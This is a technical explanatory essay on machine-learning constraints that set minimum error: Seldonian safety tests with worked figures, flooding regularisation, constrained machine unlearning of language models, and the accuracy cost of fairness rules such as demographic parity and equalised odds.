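A fully Seldonian version could use Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But the inequality requires a known limit on each squared error, and there is no such limit when the noise is normally distributed. This version also needs far more data. When Thomas and colleagues tested both versions on another regression problem, the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 points to return a solution more than half the time, and the Student version needed about 10,000.

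The method can also train models other than straight lines. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses the same split, candidate selection and safety test to train language models, and its constraint is a limit on unsafe behaviour.

### Checking a published run

*Seldonian Toolkit*, by Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, presents a software library that lets engineers build such algorithms into their own systems. In one run of the regression problem in Seldonian ML's tutorial, with 400 candidate points and 600 safety points, the library returned a line with an intercept of 0.169 and a slope of 0.174. The line's MSE on the safety data is about 1.61, and the upper bounds are −0.245 for the floor and −0.271 for the ceiling.

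These figures are enough to reconstruct the test. Adding the two bounds cancels m and leaves −0.75 + 2w = −0.516, so the margin w is 0.117 and m is 1.612. The standard deviation s must then be 0.117 × √600 / 1.283, or about 2.23. The published figures are consistent with each other and with theory, since the squares of normal errors with an average near zero have a standard deviation of about √2 times the MSE, which is 2.28 here.

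Because the example is artificial, the true MSE can be calculated from the formula. It is 1 + 0.826² + 0.169² = 1.71, well inside the permitted range. The safety data gave 1.61 because of sampling error, which is about 0.10 for 600 points.

The returned line is less accurate than it had to be. An MSE of about 1.47 on the candidate data would have qualified even with a doubled margin, but the line's MSE is 1.56. The constraints exclude lines that are too accurate, but they don't ensure that the search finds the most accurate line that remains, which is especially hard near a floor.

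In a second published run, the University of Massachusetts code fitted the 5,000 points that UMass' *Coding Environment Setup* generates and returned an intercept of 0.584 and a slope of 1.056. This line has nearly the right slope but is too high, and its true MSE is about 1.345. The toolkit's line, by contrast, is much too flat.

### A thousand trials at each size

One successful run gives little information about how often the algorithm fails, so UMass' *Plotting* ran it on data sets of 12 sizes, from 32 points to 65,536, with 1,000 trials at each size. The paper then estimated the true MSE of every returned line on about 6.5 million new points, and did the same for ordinary least squares.

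With very little data, the Seldonian algorithm returned nothing, because the margin was too wide to fit twice between 1.25 and 2.0, once above the floor and once below the ceiling. By a rough calculation, a typical sample needs about 62 safety points for the margin to fit, or just over 100 points in total. As the data increased, the algorithm returned a line more often, until the rate levelled off at around 80%. The MSE of the returned lines began near the middle of the range and fell towards 1.25.

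The lines almost never broke a constraint. The highest failure rate was 0.005 (5 trials in 1,000), compared with the permitted 0.1. Least squares returned a line every time and frequently broke the floor. The formula for the MSE suggests that it nearly always did, because even with only 32 points, the least-squares line should be inaccurate enough to meet the floor in about 2% of trials.

The doubled margin explains the 80%, which is surprising because more data usually makes a statistical test more reliable. Let u be the sampling error of the MSE on the safety data, s/√n. The search stops at a line whose MSE on the candidate data is about 1.25 + 2.56u. The test requires at least 1.25 + 1.28u on the safety data, which leaves 1.28u to spare. But the MSE on the candidate data also has a sampling error, which is √1.5 · u because there are two-thirds as many candidate points. The combined error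 is √2.5 · u, or 1.58u. If this error is normally distributed, the line passes with probability Φ(1.28/1.58) ≈ 0.79, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

The u cancels, so a larger data set does not raise the rate. Without doubling the margin, candidates would have no room to spare, and about half would fail. Tripling it would let about 95% pass, but the lines would be slightly less accurate. UMass says it is an open question whether the algorithm is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data it would almost always return a solution if a suitable one exists. The estimate suggests that the algorithm is not consistent on this problem.

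The same arithmetic explains the low failure rate. The algorithm returns a line that is too accurate only if the search proposes one, which happens in about 2% of runs, and the safety test then passes it by mistake, which happens at most about 10% of the time. Both happen in less than 0.2% of runs.

### How much data the proof needs

A line with a true MSE of exactly 1.25 is as accurate as the floor allows, but it passes the floor test only about 10% of the time, however much data is used. To pass more often, a line needs a true MSE above 1.25, and the number of safety points required depends on how far above.

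For a line with a true MSE of 1.30 and an intercept of 0, the standard deviation of the squared errors is √2 × 1.30 = 1.84. The line has an even chance of passing when the margin equals its distance from the floor, which is 0.05. Solving 1.28 × 1.84/√n = 0.05 gives an n of about 2,200. For a 90% chance, the margin has to be half the distance, which takes four times as many points.

| True MSE | Safety points for an even chance | Safety points for a 90% chance |
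|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 290 | 1,100 |
| 1.30 | 2,200 | 8,900 |
| 1.26 | 52,000 | 210,000 |

Halving the distance from the floor takes roughly four times as many points. A developer with little data therefore has to deliver a model that is clearly worse than the rule requires. With the doubled margin and the 40/60 split, the search's target MSE is about 1.47 with 1,000 points in total, 1.34 with 5,000 and 1.27 with 65,536.

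A rule that sets a maximum error also requires a safety margin, but the developer can get that margin by building a better model. With a minimum error, the margin makes the model even less accurate than the rule intended, and the only benefit of this extra loss is to prove compliance.

Classifiers are simpler to test because each answer is either right or wrong and the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which concerns predictions that guide medical treatment, uses exact binomial limits for its pass-or-fail tests. These limits don't assume that averages are normally distributed. Suppose a rule requires an error rate of at least 5%, and the tester has 200 cases and accepts a 10% risk of wrongly passing a classifier. To pass, the classifier must make at least 15 errors, a rate of 7.5%. A classifier with a true error rate of exactly 5% would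 make that many about 8% of the time. If 14 errors were enough, it would pass about 13% of the time, which is more than the accepted 10% risk.

### Other users, repeated attempts and finished models

The test applies to cases like those in the safety data. The line with a slope of 0.5 has an MSE of 1 + 0.25 × Var(X), where Var(X) is the variance of X among the people who use the model. If the model moves to a population where that variance is 0.5 instead of 1, the MSE falls to 1.125, which is below the floor, even though the line is unchanged. If the variance is above 4, the MSE is above the ceiling.

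Repeated attempts also weaken the guarantee. UMass' *Advanced Topics* warns that after "No Solution Found", the next run needs entirely new safety data. New data keep the risk of each run at 10%, but the risks accumulate if a developer keeps trying until a candidate passes. If every candidate has an MSE just below 1.25, each has nearly a 10% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of seven passes is about 52%.

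*Certify, Report, or Refuse* avoids this problem by fixing the list of candidates before anyone sees the test results and dividing the total risk among the tests. With ten candidate lines and a total risk of 0.1, each line gets a risk of 0.01. A line with a true MSE of 1.30 would then need about 7,300 safety data points for an even chance of passing, up from about 2,200. Adding another candidate after seeing which ones failed would require a new argument that the method is still valid.

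A regulator may have no control over how a model was trained, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can't regulate a model that someone else has trained. The algorithm's safety test would still work on its own, because it doesn't depend on where the model came from. A regulator with fresh data could use the test to accept or reject the model, but the developer would have to make any repairs.

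### Shown and attainable accuracy

Even a perfect test of the MSE measures only the model's original predictions, which users can change. Suppose a line with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0 passes the test with its true MSE of 1.25. A user who doubles every prediction gets a slope of 1 and an MSE of 1.0, the lowest possible. Subtracting 0.584 from each prediction of the University of Massachusetts line likewise reduces its MSE from about 1.345 to 1.003.

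A floor on the MSE restricts a model's shown accuracy, which is its accuracy when someone tests it as delivered. It does not restrict the model's attainable accuracy, which is the best that someone could get from it with further effort, for instance by correcting its outputs or training it more.

The gap between the two can be as large as the rule permits. A user can recover X, the best prediction of Y, from any sloping line by subtracting the intercept from its predictions and dividing by the slope. This fails only for a flat line, and the ring contains just one. It predicts 0 for everyone and lies on the outer edge, with an MSE of exactly 2.0. Every other line that satisfies both constraints has an attainable MSE of 1.0. Two users who receive different permitted lines may not need to work out a correction. If one line has a slope of 0.5 and the other 1.5, they can average their predictions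 instead.

The same weakness is more extreme in classifiers. A yes-or-no classifier that is wrong in 95% of cases meets almost any minimum error, but a user can reverse its answers and be right in 95% of cases. When the two classes are equally common, the answers are least informative at an error rate of 50%, so a minimum error above 50% requires them to contain information about the truth.

Random noise is harder to undo. Suppose the developer starts with the best prediction, X, and adds independent noise with a variance of 0.25, so the MSE is 1.25. If a user multiplies each answer by c, the MSE becomes

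1 + (1 − c)² + 0.25c².

The MSE is lowest at c = 0.8, where it is 1 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 1.2. Shrinking the answers recovers a fifth of the lost accuracy, and a user who has only one answer per case and doesn't know X can't recover the rest. To keep the attainable MSE at 1.25 against such a user, the developer would need noise with a variance of 1/3, which would make the shown MSE 1.33.

Users can remove this protection if they can repeat a question and average the answers. When the model adds fresh noise each time, the average of ten answers has a noise variance of 0.025, and the MSE falls to about 1.025. The developer can prevent this by storing the noise, so that the same question always gets the same answer. But a user can then ask about slightly different values of X and average those answers, unless the noise changes smoothly from one value to the next. Smooth noise distorts the prediction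 curve in a fixed way, and anyone with enough true values of Y can measure the distortion and correct it.

How easily someone can raise a model's accuracy depends on what they already have. A user needs some cases with known outcomes to discover that the predictions need doubling. With 20 cases, they could estimate a new intercept and slope for the predictions and reach an MSE of about 1.1. The limited model doesn't help in this example, because the user could fit a line from scratch with the same 20 cases. A limited model could help if it were a large neural network, because training one takes enormous amounts of data, while correcting a simple distortion in its outputs might take a few dozen cases.

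A rule could try to limit attainable accuracy directly. If users can only shift and rescale the predictions, the lowest MSE they can reach is Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the predictions and Y. Var(Y) is 2 here, so requiring an attainable MSE of at least 1.25 limits ρ² to at most 0.375. Every sloping line without noise fails, because its ρ² is 0.5. Shifting the predictions or rescaling them by a nonzero factor doesn't change ρ², so neither can make a failing model pass.

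The correlation is not an average of one quantity per case, so the basic safety test can't handle it. UMass describes an extension by Stephen Giguere that could. The user types a formula made of simpler quantities, and the algorithm computes a confidence interval for each quantity and combines the intervals into a bound on the whole formula. The correlation can be written as a formula of this kind, using quantities such as the averages of the predictions, of their squares and of their products with Y.

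Even this rule covers only shifting and rescaling a single answer per case. Someone who can average repeated answers, combine several models or retrain the model may get more accurate results. A tester can try those methods too. If one succeeds, the attainable accuracy is too high, but a failed attempt proves much less, because someone else may have a better method or more data.

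## What happens in training when accuracy is both rewarded and limited?

The Seldonian algorithm finds its line by scoring one candidate after another, which is practical for a model with only two parameters. Developers instead train networks with billions of parameters by gradient descent. They compute the gradient ∇L, which points in the direction where the error L rises fastest, and move the parameters a small step the opposite way. If a floor on the error binds, enough of these steps will take the error below it.

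### A floor on the quantity being minimised

The usual way to bring a constraint into gradient descent is to add it to the objective with a weight λ, the multiplier, which is zero or positive. For the floor L ≥ c, this gives the Lagrangian

L(θ) + λ(c − L(θ)).

When the error is below the floor, the added term is positive and acts as a penalty. The gradient of the whole expression is (1 − λ)∇L. This is a multiple of the ordinary gradient for any λ, so λ can change only the speed of training and whether the error falls or rises.

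In the regression problem, a line at a distance d from the best line has an MSE of 1 + d², so the MSE equals the floor of 1.25 on the circle where d = 0.5. With λ = 0.5, training lowers the MSE at half speed, crosses the circle and ends at the best line, whose MSE of 1 is below the floor. With λ = 1.5, every step raises the MSE, which grows without limit because a line can be arbitrarily wrong.

At a solution on the circle, the gradient of the Lagrangian must be zero. Since ∇L is not zero there, λ must be exactly 1. But when λ is 1, the Lagrangian is 1.25 for every line and its gradient is zero everywhere, so the correct multiplier doesn't help find the line.

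Developers can also adjust λ during training, raising it while the error is below the floor and lowering it while the error is above. But λ rises past 1 only after the error has fallen too low, and drops back below 1 only after the error has risen too high, so near the floor the error keeps swinging around 1.25. Adding a quadratic term, (μ/2)(c − L)² with a positive μ, damps the swings. When λ = 1, gradient descent on this term lowers the error if it is above the floor and raises it if it is below. The objective with this term added is called an augmented Lagrangian.

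### Flooding

A simpler rule reverses the direction of training whenever the error gets too low. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, call it flooding. If J is the ordinary objective, measured on the training data, and b is a chosen flood level, training minimises

|J − b| + b.

When J is above b, this expression equals J and training proceeds as usual. When J is below b, the expression equals 2b − J, so the gradient reverses and training raises J. In the Lagrangian, λ is 0 above b and 2 below it.

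Suppose the regression line starts at a distance d = 1 from the best line, the flood level is 1.25, and each step moves the line by 0.1 times the gradient. The loss, 1 + d², has gradient 2d, so a downhill step multiplies d by 0.8 and an uphill step multiplies it by 1.2.

| Step | Distance d | MSE | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 2.000 | down |
| 1 | 0.800 | 1.640 | down |
| 2 | 0.640 | 1.410 | down |
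| 3 | 0.512 | 1.262 | down |
| 4 | 0.410 | 1.168 | up |
| 5 | 0.492 | 1.242 | up |
| 6 | 0.590 | 1.348 | down |
| 7 | 0.472 | 1.223 | up |

The error keeps crossing 1.25, and smaller steps would narrow the swings but not stop them. The line moves either straight towards the best line or straight away from it, so its starting point alone determines whether it ends up too high, too flat or too steep.

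Flooding is meant to make a model more accurate on new data, although it resembles an error floor. A classifier usually trains on a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class, rather than on the share of examples it gets wrong. If it gives the correct class a probability of 97% on every training example, it makes no mistakes and has a loss of 0.03. Further training can still lower the loss by making the model more confident, and Ishida and colleagues argue that this overconfidence harms performance on new data. A small flood level stops the loss from reaching zero while the model still classifies every training example correctly.

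Flooding's clearest gains came on artificial data with some deliberately wrong labels. In one problem with two overlapping groups, it raised test accuracy from 90.5% to 92.1% when 1% of the labels were wrong, and from 78.4% to 83.6% when 10% were. The best flood level rose from 0.17 to 0.32 over the same range, which makes sense because wrong labels raise the lowest error a model can reach without memorising. Stopping training early gave part of the benefit. In another problem, for example, accuracy was 78.5% with full training, 83.9% with early stopping and 85.8% with flooding.

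On standard image collections the effect was smaller. Accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, rose from 88.1% to 89.6% in one setup and dropped from 75.4% to 75.3% in another. Ishida and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary across repeated runs, so the smallest differences mean little. They suggest that the back-and-forth steps move the model into regions where small parameter changes barely affect the loss, and they did observe such flattening. They also prove that flooding improves the estimate of a model's true loss if the flood level is below that loss. But the theorem applies to one fixed model, so it doesn't show that training will find a better one.

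Flooding controls only the average loss, so an example with a loss of zero can offset another with a loss of 2b. *AdaFlood* (Bae, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) reports that a 2022 study found flooding could produce models that differed in accuracy and in their predictions for individual cases. That study's method, iFlood, applies the flooding formula to each example's loss before averaging. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025) identifies this order as the key difference between the two methods.

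Bae and colleagues object that setting the same loss level for every individual example is also wrong. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, iFlood drove the loss to 0.03 for a clear image, an ambiguous one and a mislabelled one. They instead set a separate level for each image using models that had not trained on it, so the loss could fall to zero for the clear image but stay high for the mislabelled one. This generally gave better results than the earlier methods. *Flooding Regularization for Stable Training of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) applied flooding to image generators that train against a second network, and found that it worked best with levels well away from the loss's upper and lower bounds.

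None of these methods would satisfy a rule that requires inaccurate predictions. They limit how low the loss on the training data can go, and when they work, the error on new cases falls.

### Low error on one set, high error on another

Most developers who train a model to be inaccurate want it to be inaccurate only about some things. In unlearning, they change a trained model to remove particular knowledge, such as the contents of a copyrighted book. They use a forget set, on which the model should do badly, and a retain set, on which it should still do well. L_f and L_r are the average losses on the forget set and the retain set.

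Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, set a floor on the forget loss L_f and minimise the retain loss L_r subject to L_f ≥ α. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) instead constrains the retain loss, maximising the forget loss while holding the loss on less closely related retain data at its original value. *GRIN+* (2026), a method for medical data, looks for the smallest parameter change that raises the forget loss by at least one set amount and the retain loss by at most another.

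A model with one parameter, x, shows how the two losses conflict. Let the retain loss be x² and the forget loss be (x + 1)². A model trained equally on both sets has x = −0.5 and a loss of 0.25 on each. Retraining from scratch without the forget set gives x = 0, with a retain loss of 0 and a forget loss of 1. A floor of 1 on the forget loss would therefore still allow a retain loss of 0.

Suppose the floor is 4. The permitted value with the lowest retain loss is x = 1, where that loss is 1. The Lagrangian is x² + λ(4 − (x + 1)²), and its gradient is zero at x = 1 when λ = 0.5. With λ fixed at 0.5, gradient descent ends at x = 1. This was impossible in the regression problem, where the objective and the floor applied to the same quantity. But λ still has to be right. If it is 1 or more, the Lagrangian has no lowest point and x grows forever.

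For a real network, the conflict depends on the directions of the gradients of the forget loss and the retain loss. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) measures it by their dot product. If the dot product is positive, a small step in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest also raises the retain loss. If it is zero, the step leaves the retain loss unchanged, to a first approximation. If it is negative enough, raising the forget loss also improves the model on the retain set.

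### Four ways to raise the forget loss

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which takes ordinary training steps in reverse on the forget set, minimising −L_f with no limit and no retain set. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) writes several common unlearning methods as one constrained problem, with gradient ascent as a case that has no constraint.

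In the one-parameter example with a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent from x = −0.5 raises the forget loss past the floor of 4 on the eighth step and does not stop there. After 20 steps, the forget loss is about 367 and the retain loss has risen from 0.25 to about 330.

Language models have a similar problem. If a model gives the correct next word probability p, its loss is −log p, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. The push on that word's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.1 when p is 90% and 0.99 when p is 1%. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on words to which the model already gives a low probability. The same parameters produce the answers to other questions, so those answers get worse too.

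Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, observed this on TOFU, a benchmark with biographies of 200 invented authors. Under gradient ascent, the model's general usefulness quickly fell to zero and it began to write gibberish. Its forgetting, which they judged by similarity to a model retrained without the forget set, improved briefly and then also got worse.

They propose minimising the average of

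(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where p₀ is the original model's probability for the same answer and β is a positive setting. This quantity can't go below zero. Its gradient is the gradient from gradient ascent multiplied by 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β), a weight that starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. With β = 1, an answer at one hundredth of its original probability has a weight of about 0.02. With β = 0.1 the weight is still 0.77, and as β approaches zero the method turns into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the model drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly. But the method has no target level of forgetting, and the push never quite reaches zero.

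A capped penalty does have a target. It adds (μ/2) · max(0, α − L_f)² to the retain loss, so the push ends when the forget loss reaches α. On its own, the penalty stops slightly short of a binding floor, because some violation has to remain to hold the model up against the pull of the retain loss. In the one-parameter example with μ = 10, the forget loss settles at about 3.95 instead of 4. Choi and colleagues correct this by adding a multiplier, which they update by the rule

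λ ← max(0, λ + μ(α − L_f)).

A small but persistent shortfall makes λ grow until the forget loss reaches its floor, α. When the forget loss is above α, λ shrinks, and at zero their algorithm skips the forgetting step entirely, which they present as a way to avoid unnecessary forgetting. But if the floor binds, λ can't normally stay at zero, because training on the retain set alone would lower the forget loss again. It can stay there only if training has reached parameters that are good for the retain set and also satisfy the floor.

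*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) minimises a forgetting measure F while keeping the retain loss L_r at or below ε, a limit slightly above the original retain loss. F is the average squared difference between the highest word score and the mean score, so it reaches zero when the model considers every word equally likely. The paper uses a primal-dual method, which alternates between updating the model and updating a multiplier λ. Each model step lowers F + λ(L_r − ε), and then λ rises if the retain loss is above ε or falls if it is below.

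| Method | Quantity that training minimises | Has a lower bound? | When the push to forget ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −L_f | no | never |
| Capped penalty | L_r + (μ/2) · max(0, α − L_f)² | yes | when L_f reaches α |
| Negative preference optimisation | average of (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) | yes | fades as p falls |
| Primal-dual | F + λ(L_r − ε), with λ adjusted | yes, if F has one | when F reaches its minimum |

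A very high forget loss can reveal the right answer, just as reversing the output of a yes-or-no classifier that is wrong in 95% of cases makes it right in 95%. On four-choice questions, guessing gives a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. At a loss of 4.6, the right answer has a probability of about 1% and can be identified as the least likely option. Training the model to give all four options equal probability avoids this.

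### What constrained methods achieved

Entesari and colleagues tested their method on TOFU by making models forget 10% of its authors. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, the score for successful forgetting rose from 0.08 to 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, and general usefulness rose slightly, from 0.66 to 0.68. Negative preference optimisation, an older method, reached 0.68 for forgetting and lowered usefulness to 0.51. The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because all the older methods used a fixed trade-off weight of 1 and might have done better with tuning.

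A model retrained without the forgotten authors scored 0.69 for forgetting. The constrained model scored 0.91, so it did worse on those authors than a model never trained on them. A score that keeps rising past 0.69 rewards excessive forgetting, which Entesari and colleagues warn may make the material easier to relearn. Fluency, as rated by another language model, also fell from 9.8 to 7.8 out of 10. They attribute the drop to incoherent answers about the forgotten authors.

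Results on real news articles were less favourable. With Llama 2 7B, the method lowered the score for remembered news from 0.61 to 0.29, close to the 0.25 of a retrained model. But it also lowered the retain score from 0.56 to 0.40. A simple weighted combination of the two losses lowered the retain score only to 0.48, though the model forgot slightly less.

*BLADE* (2026) tested weakened versions of a constrained method. When the constraint was not enforced, the model collapsed and its combined score was 0.233, compared with 0.459 and 0.506 for two other weakened versions. The version that scored 0.459 trained all the parameters instead of a restricted set, and its retain score fell from 0.658 to 0.306. Of the forgetting losses tried, only a bounded one that levels off by itself worked with the constraint.

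Choi and colleagues compared methods at matched levels of forgetting, which is fairer than comparing methods that differ in both forgetting and usefulness. They report that adding their multiplier rule to existing methods improved usefulness on TOFU after forgetting. This supports the idea that some usefulness is lost because models forget more than the target requires.

### Why the model ends up at the limit

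When a constraint binds, the best permitted model normally lies exactly on the boundary of what the constraint allows. If it had room to spare, training could still make it more accurate. In *Learning Samples Importance*, Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026) give each forget example its own constraint. On TOFU, about 80% of these constraints were active, meaning they influenced the solution. In an image task that required the model to classify every digit correctly by a margin, 0.47% of the constraints were active.

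A model on the boundary has no margin for sampling error. Suppose the losses on individual forget examples have a standard deviation of 1 and the set contains 400 examples. The standard error of the average loss is then about 0.05. A model with a measured forget loss of exactly 4 would have a true average loss below 4 about half the time, even if training had not used those examples.

Training used these particular questions, which makes the problem worse, because it raised the loss on them and may have had less effect on other questions about the same subject. The measured forget loss is therefore probably higher than the true loss, which may be below the floor. Choi and colleagues tested paraphrased questions to check whether rewording changed the results.

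Developers can aim above the floor to allow for this, as UMass did by doubling the safety margin in its search. With 400 fresh examples, 90% confidence requires a margin of about 1.28 × 0.05 = 0.064, so the target would be 4.064. Theory for large networks doesn't remove the need for a margin. Boero and colleagues prove only that their trained model nearly satisfies its constraints on average. The possible violation shrinks as the data grow and the models become more flexible. Their proof assumes that some model satisfies every constraint with room to spare.

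### The price of a stricter floor

The multiplier at the solution, λ, is also the rate at which the best retain loss rises as the constraint tightens. In the one-parameter example, λ is 0.5 at a floor of 4. Raising the floor to 4.1 should therefore raise the best retain loss by about 0.05, and the exact figure is 0.0503. The safety margin of 0.064 raises it by about 0.032. For large changes, this estimate is too low. Raising the floor from 4 to 9 raises the loss by 3, not 2.5, because λ increases as the floor rises.

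The Lagrange multiplier on a limit is the rate at which the lowest permitted error rises as the limit becomes stricter. For a floor on the error being minimized, the multiplier is always 1, because the lowest permitted error is the floor. Raising the floor by 0.1 therefore raises the error by 0.1. A multiplier of zero means that a slightly stricter limit would not raise the error.

Boero and colleagues prove a general version. If developers tighten the limits on many examples, the best achievable objective worsens by at least the average of λ times the tightening, minus an allowance for the gap between the original problem and its Lagrangian form. They also trained a second network to predict λ for unseen examples. Its predictions were informative on handwritten digits. A seven that resembled a one had a high λ, and adding constraints with higher predicted λ worsened the objective more.

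On TOFU, the predicted multipliers for unseen examples had almost no rank correlation with separately computed ones (−0.05), so a developer could not have used them to tell which new facts would be hard to remove. The method still unlearned well. Its predictions on the retain set differed from the original model's by 0.084 on a standard measure of divergence, compared with 0.106 when each training example had its own multiplier.

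### When accuracy training resumes

A floor holds only while something enforces it. If a developer drops the constraint in the one-parameter example and trains on the retain set again, x returns from 1 to 0 and the forget loss drops from 4 to 1, even without any of the forgotten material. If the new training data include that material, the model can return to x = −0.5, where the forget loss is 0.25.

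Further training usually keeps a model's error below a required maximum, unless the model overfits. But if a constraint sets a minimum error and the model is already at that minimum, further training pushes the model towards violating the constraint. Anyone who updates the model therefore has to include the constraint in training again or retest whether the model meets it.

Choi and colleagues try to make the floor on forget loss hold when the parameters change slightly. For any set of parameters, they look for the nearby set with the lowest forget loss and require even that loss to be high. They caution that this covers only small parameter changes and does not by itself imply resistance to clever prompts or deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge. Entesari and colleagues did not test their models against relearning.

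### Constraints that cost nothing

The price of a constraint can be zero when, as Fazelpour pointed out, one of many nearly equally accurate models already satisfies it. Let L* be the lowest achievable error and ε a difference too small to matter. The set of nearly equally accurate models contains every model with

L(θ) ≤ L* + ε.

Researchers also call it the Rashomon set.

If a floor on the objective itself is above L* + ε, it rules out every model within ε of the best objective value. In the regression problem with ε = 0.01, the nearly best lines lie within 0.1 of the best line, but every permitted line is at least 0.5 away from it.

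A model may be able to meet the constraint without losing any of the rewarded accuracy when the two concern different things. Suppose the one-parameter model gains a second parameter, y, that affects only the forget set, so the forget loss is (x + 1)² + y². Setting x = 0 and y = √3 meets the floor of 4 on the forget loss with a retain loss of 0, compared with 1 before. Large networks have many more parameters to adjust, but knowledge of related subjects may depend on the same ones, and then there may be no way to raise the forget loss without also raising the retain loss. This may partly explain why Entesari and colleagues found no loss of usefulness with one model on the invented authors and a substantial loss on the news articles.

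A measured drop in accuracy may also come from a poor search. In *ConflictGuide*, Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent repeatedly edit the training code of models with two competing goals. When the agent received only one overall score, 7.2% of its edits improved both goals. When it also received each edit's effect on each goal, that share rose to 13.1%, and the share of edits that worsened both fell from 29.0% to 20.7%.

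## Do fairness requirements make a model less accurate?

Most fairness rules for predictive models limit a difference between groups, such as the difference between the share of men and the share of women who get a loan. The rules rarely state a minimum error, but such a limit implies one if the most accurate models break it. That minimum depends on which difference the rule limits and on how well a model can predict for each group.

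### Three definitions of fairness

Let Y be the true outcome, 1 if the applicant would repay a loan and 0 if not. Let Ŷ be the model's decision, 1 to approve the loan and 0 to refuse it, and let A be the applicant's group, 0 or 1. A group's base rate is the share of its members with Y = 1.

Demographic parity requires the model to approve the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

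Equal recall compares only the people who would repay. Recall is the share of true cases that a model identifies, and it has to be the same in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1).

Equalised odds requires this equation to hold for Y = 0 as well, so people who would default must also have the same chance of approval in both groups. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed both equalised odds and equal recall, which it calls "equal opportunity".

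A perfect model, with Ŷ = Y for everyone, satisfies equal recall and equalised odds because it approves every good borrower and no bad ones in either group. It satisfies demographic parity only if both groups have the same base rate. Demographic parity can therefore force errors on a model that would otherwise make none, while the other two requirements reduce accuracy only if the model was imperfect without them.

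Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity for this reason and because it guarantees little. A bank could satisfy it by approving qualified borrowers in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. This can happen without bad intent if the bank has few past records for one group and can't tell which of that group's applicants are qualified.

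### Demographic parity with unequal base rates

Suppose 50% of the first group and 30% of the second would repay. If the bank approves 40% of the first group, it must wrongly refuse at least 10% of that group. In general, a group's error rate is at least the difference between the share that would repay and the share the bank approves. Under demographic parity, the bank approves the same share, r, of each group, so the error rates are at least |0.5 − r| and |0.3 − r|. For any r, these add up to at least 0.2.

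Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general result:

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |P(Y = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y = 1 | A = 1)|,

where Err₀ and Err₁ are the two groups' error rates. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of at least half the gap in base rates, which is 10% here. The proof assumes a yes-or-no outcome and exact parity. It assumes nothing about the learning algorithm or the amount of data, so better training can't get around it.

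A bank that could predict repayment perfectly could reach the bound in several ways. It could approve 40% of each group and be wrong about 10% of each. It could also approve 50% of each, which would produce no mistakes in the first group but give 20% of the second group loans they could not repay.

The choice of approval rate matters when the groups differ in size. If the first group makes up 90% of applicants, approving 50% of each group gives an overall error rate of only 2%, with all the errors in the smaller group. A developer who minimises the overall error would choose this rate. Zhao and Gordon warn that the overall error can be small even when the error for a minority is large.

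The same method of proof also covers a rule that allows approval rates to differ somewhat. If they may differ by 5 percentage points, the error rates must add up to at least 15% instead of 20%.

The bound sets a minimum error for models that satisfy parity, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring parity. If the best model without any fairness rule errs on 15% of each group, its error rates add up to 30%, well above the bound of 20%. Requiring parity may still make that model less accurate, but the bound doesn't imply that it will.

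### Random answers for the better-served group

Equalised odds reduces accuracy when a model predicts better for one group than for the other. Suppose a classifier looks for a disease in two groups of 300 patients, each with 100 ill people. It finds 90 of the ill patients in the first group and 70 in the second, so its recall is 90% and 70%. In each group it wrongly flags 20 of the 200 healthy patients, a false alarm rate of 10%.

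If nobody knows how to improve the predictions for the second group, the developer can satisfy the rule only by making the first group's predictions worse. Hardt and colleagues do this after training, by replacing some of the answers at random. In this example, a random 75% of the first group's patients get the classifier's answer. Another 22.5% are told that they are healthy and 2.5% that they are ill, whatever their test results. Recall in the first group is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.025 = 70%, and the false alarm rate is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.025 = 10%, so both rates match the second group's.

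The classifier now misses 20 more ill patients. It finds no more ill patients in the second group and raises as many false alarms as before, so nobody is better off.

The method needs less randomness if the model gives each person a score. The developer then sets two thresholds for a group. People above the higher one get a yes, people below the lower one get a no, and those in between get a random answer. Equal recall needs no randomness, because one suitable threshold per group is enough.

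Hardt and colleagues measured the loss from fairness rules using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with data on race and on whether each person later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. They imagined a lender that profits from a loan if the chance of repayment is above 82%, and chose the most profitable score thresholds under each rule.

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
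| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal recall | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

These figures measure profit, which differs from accuracy because a bad loan costs this lender about 4.6 times as much as failing to make a good one. Equalised odds reduces profit more than equal recall does because the scores predict best for white borrowers, and the lender may no longer use that extra precision. Equalised odds also makes lending more cautious, so good borrowers in every group find it slightly harder to get a loan.

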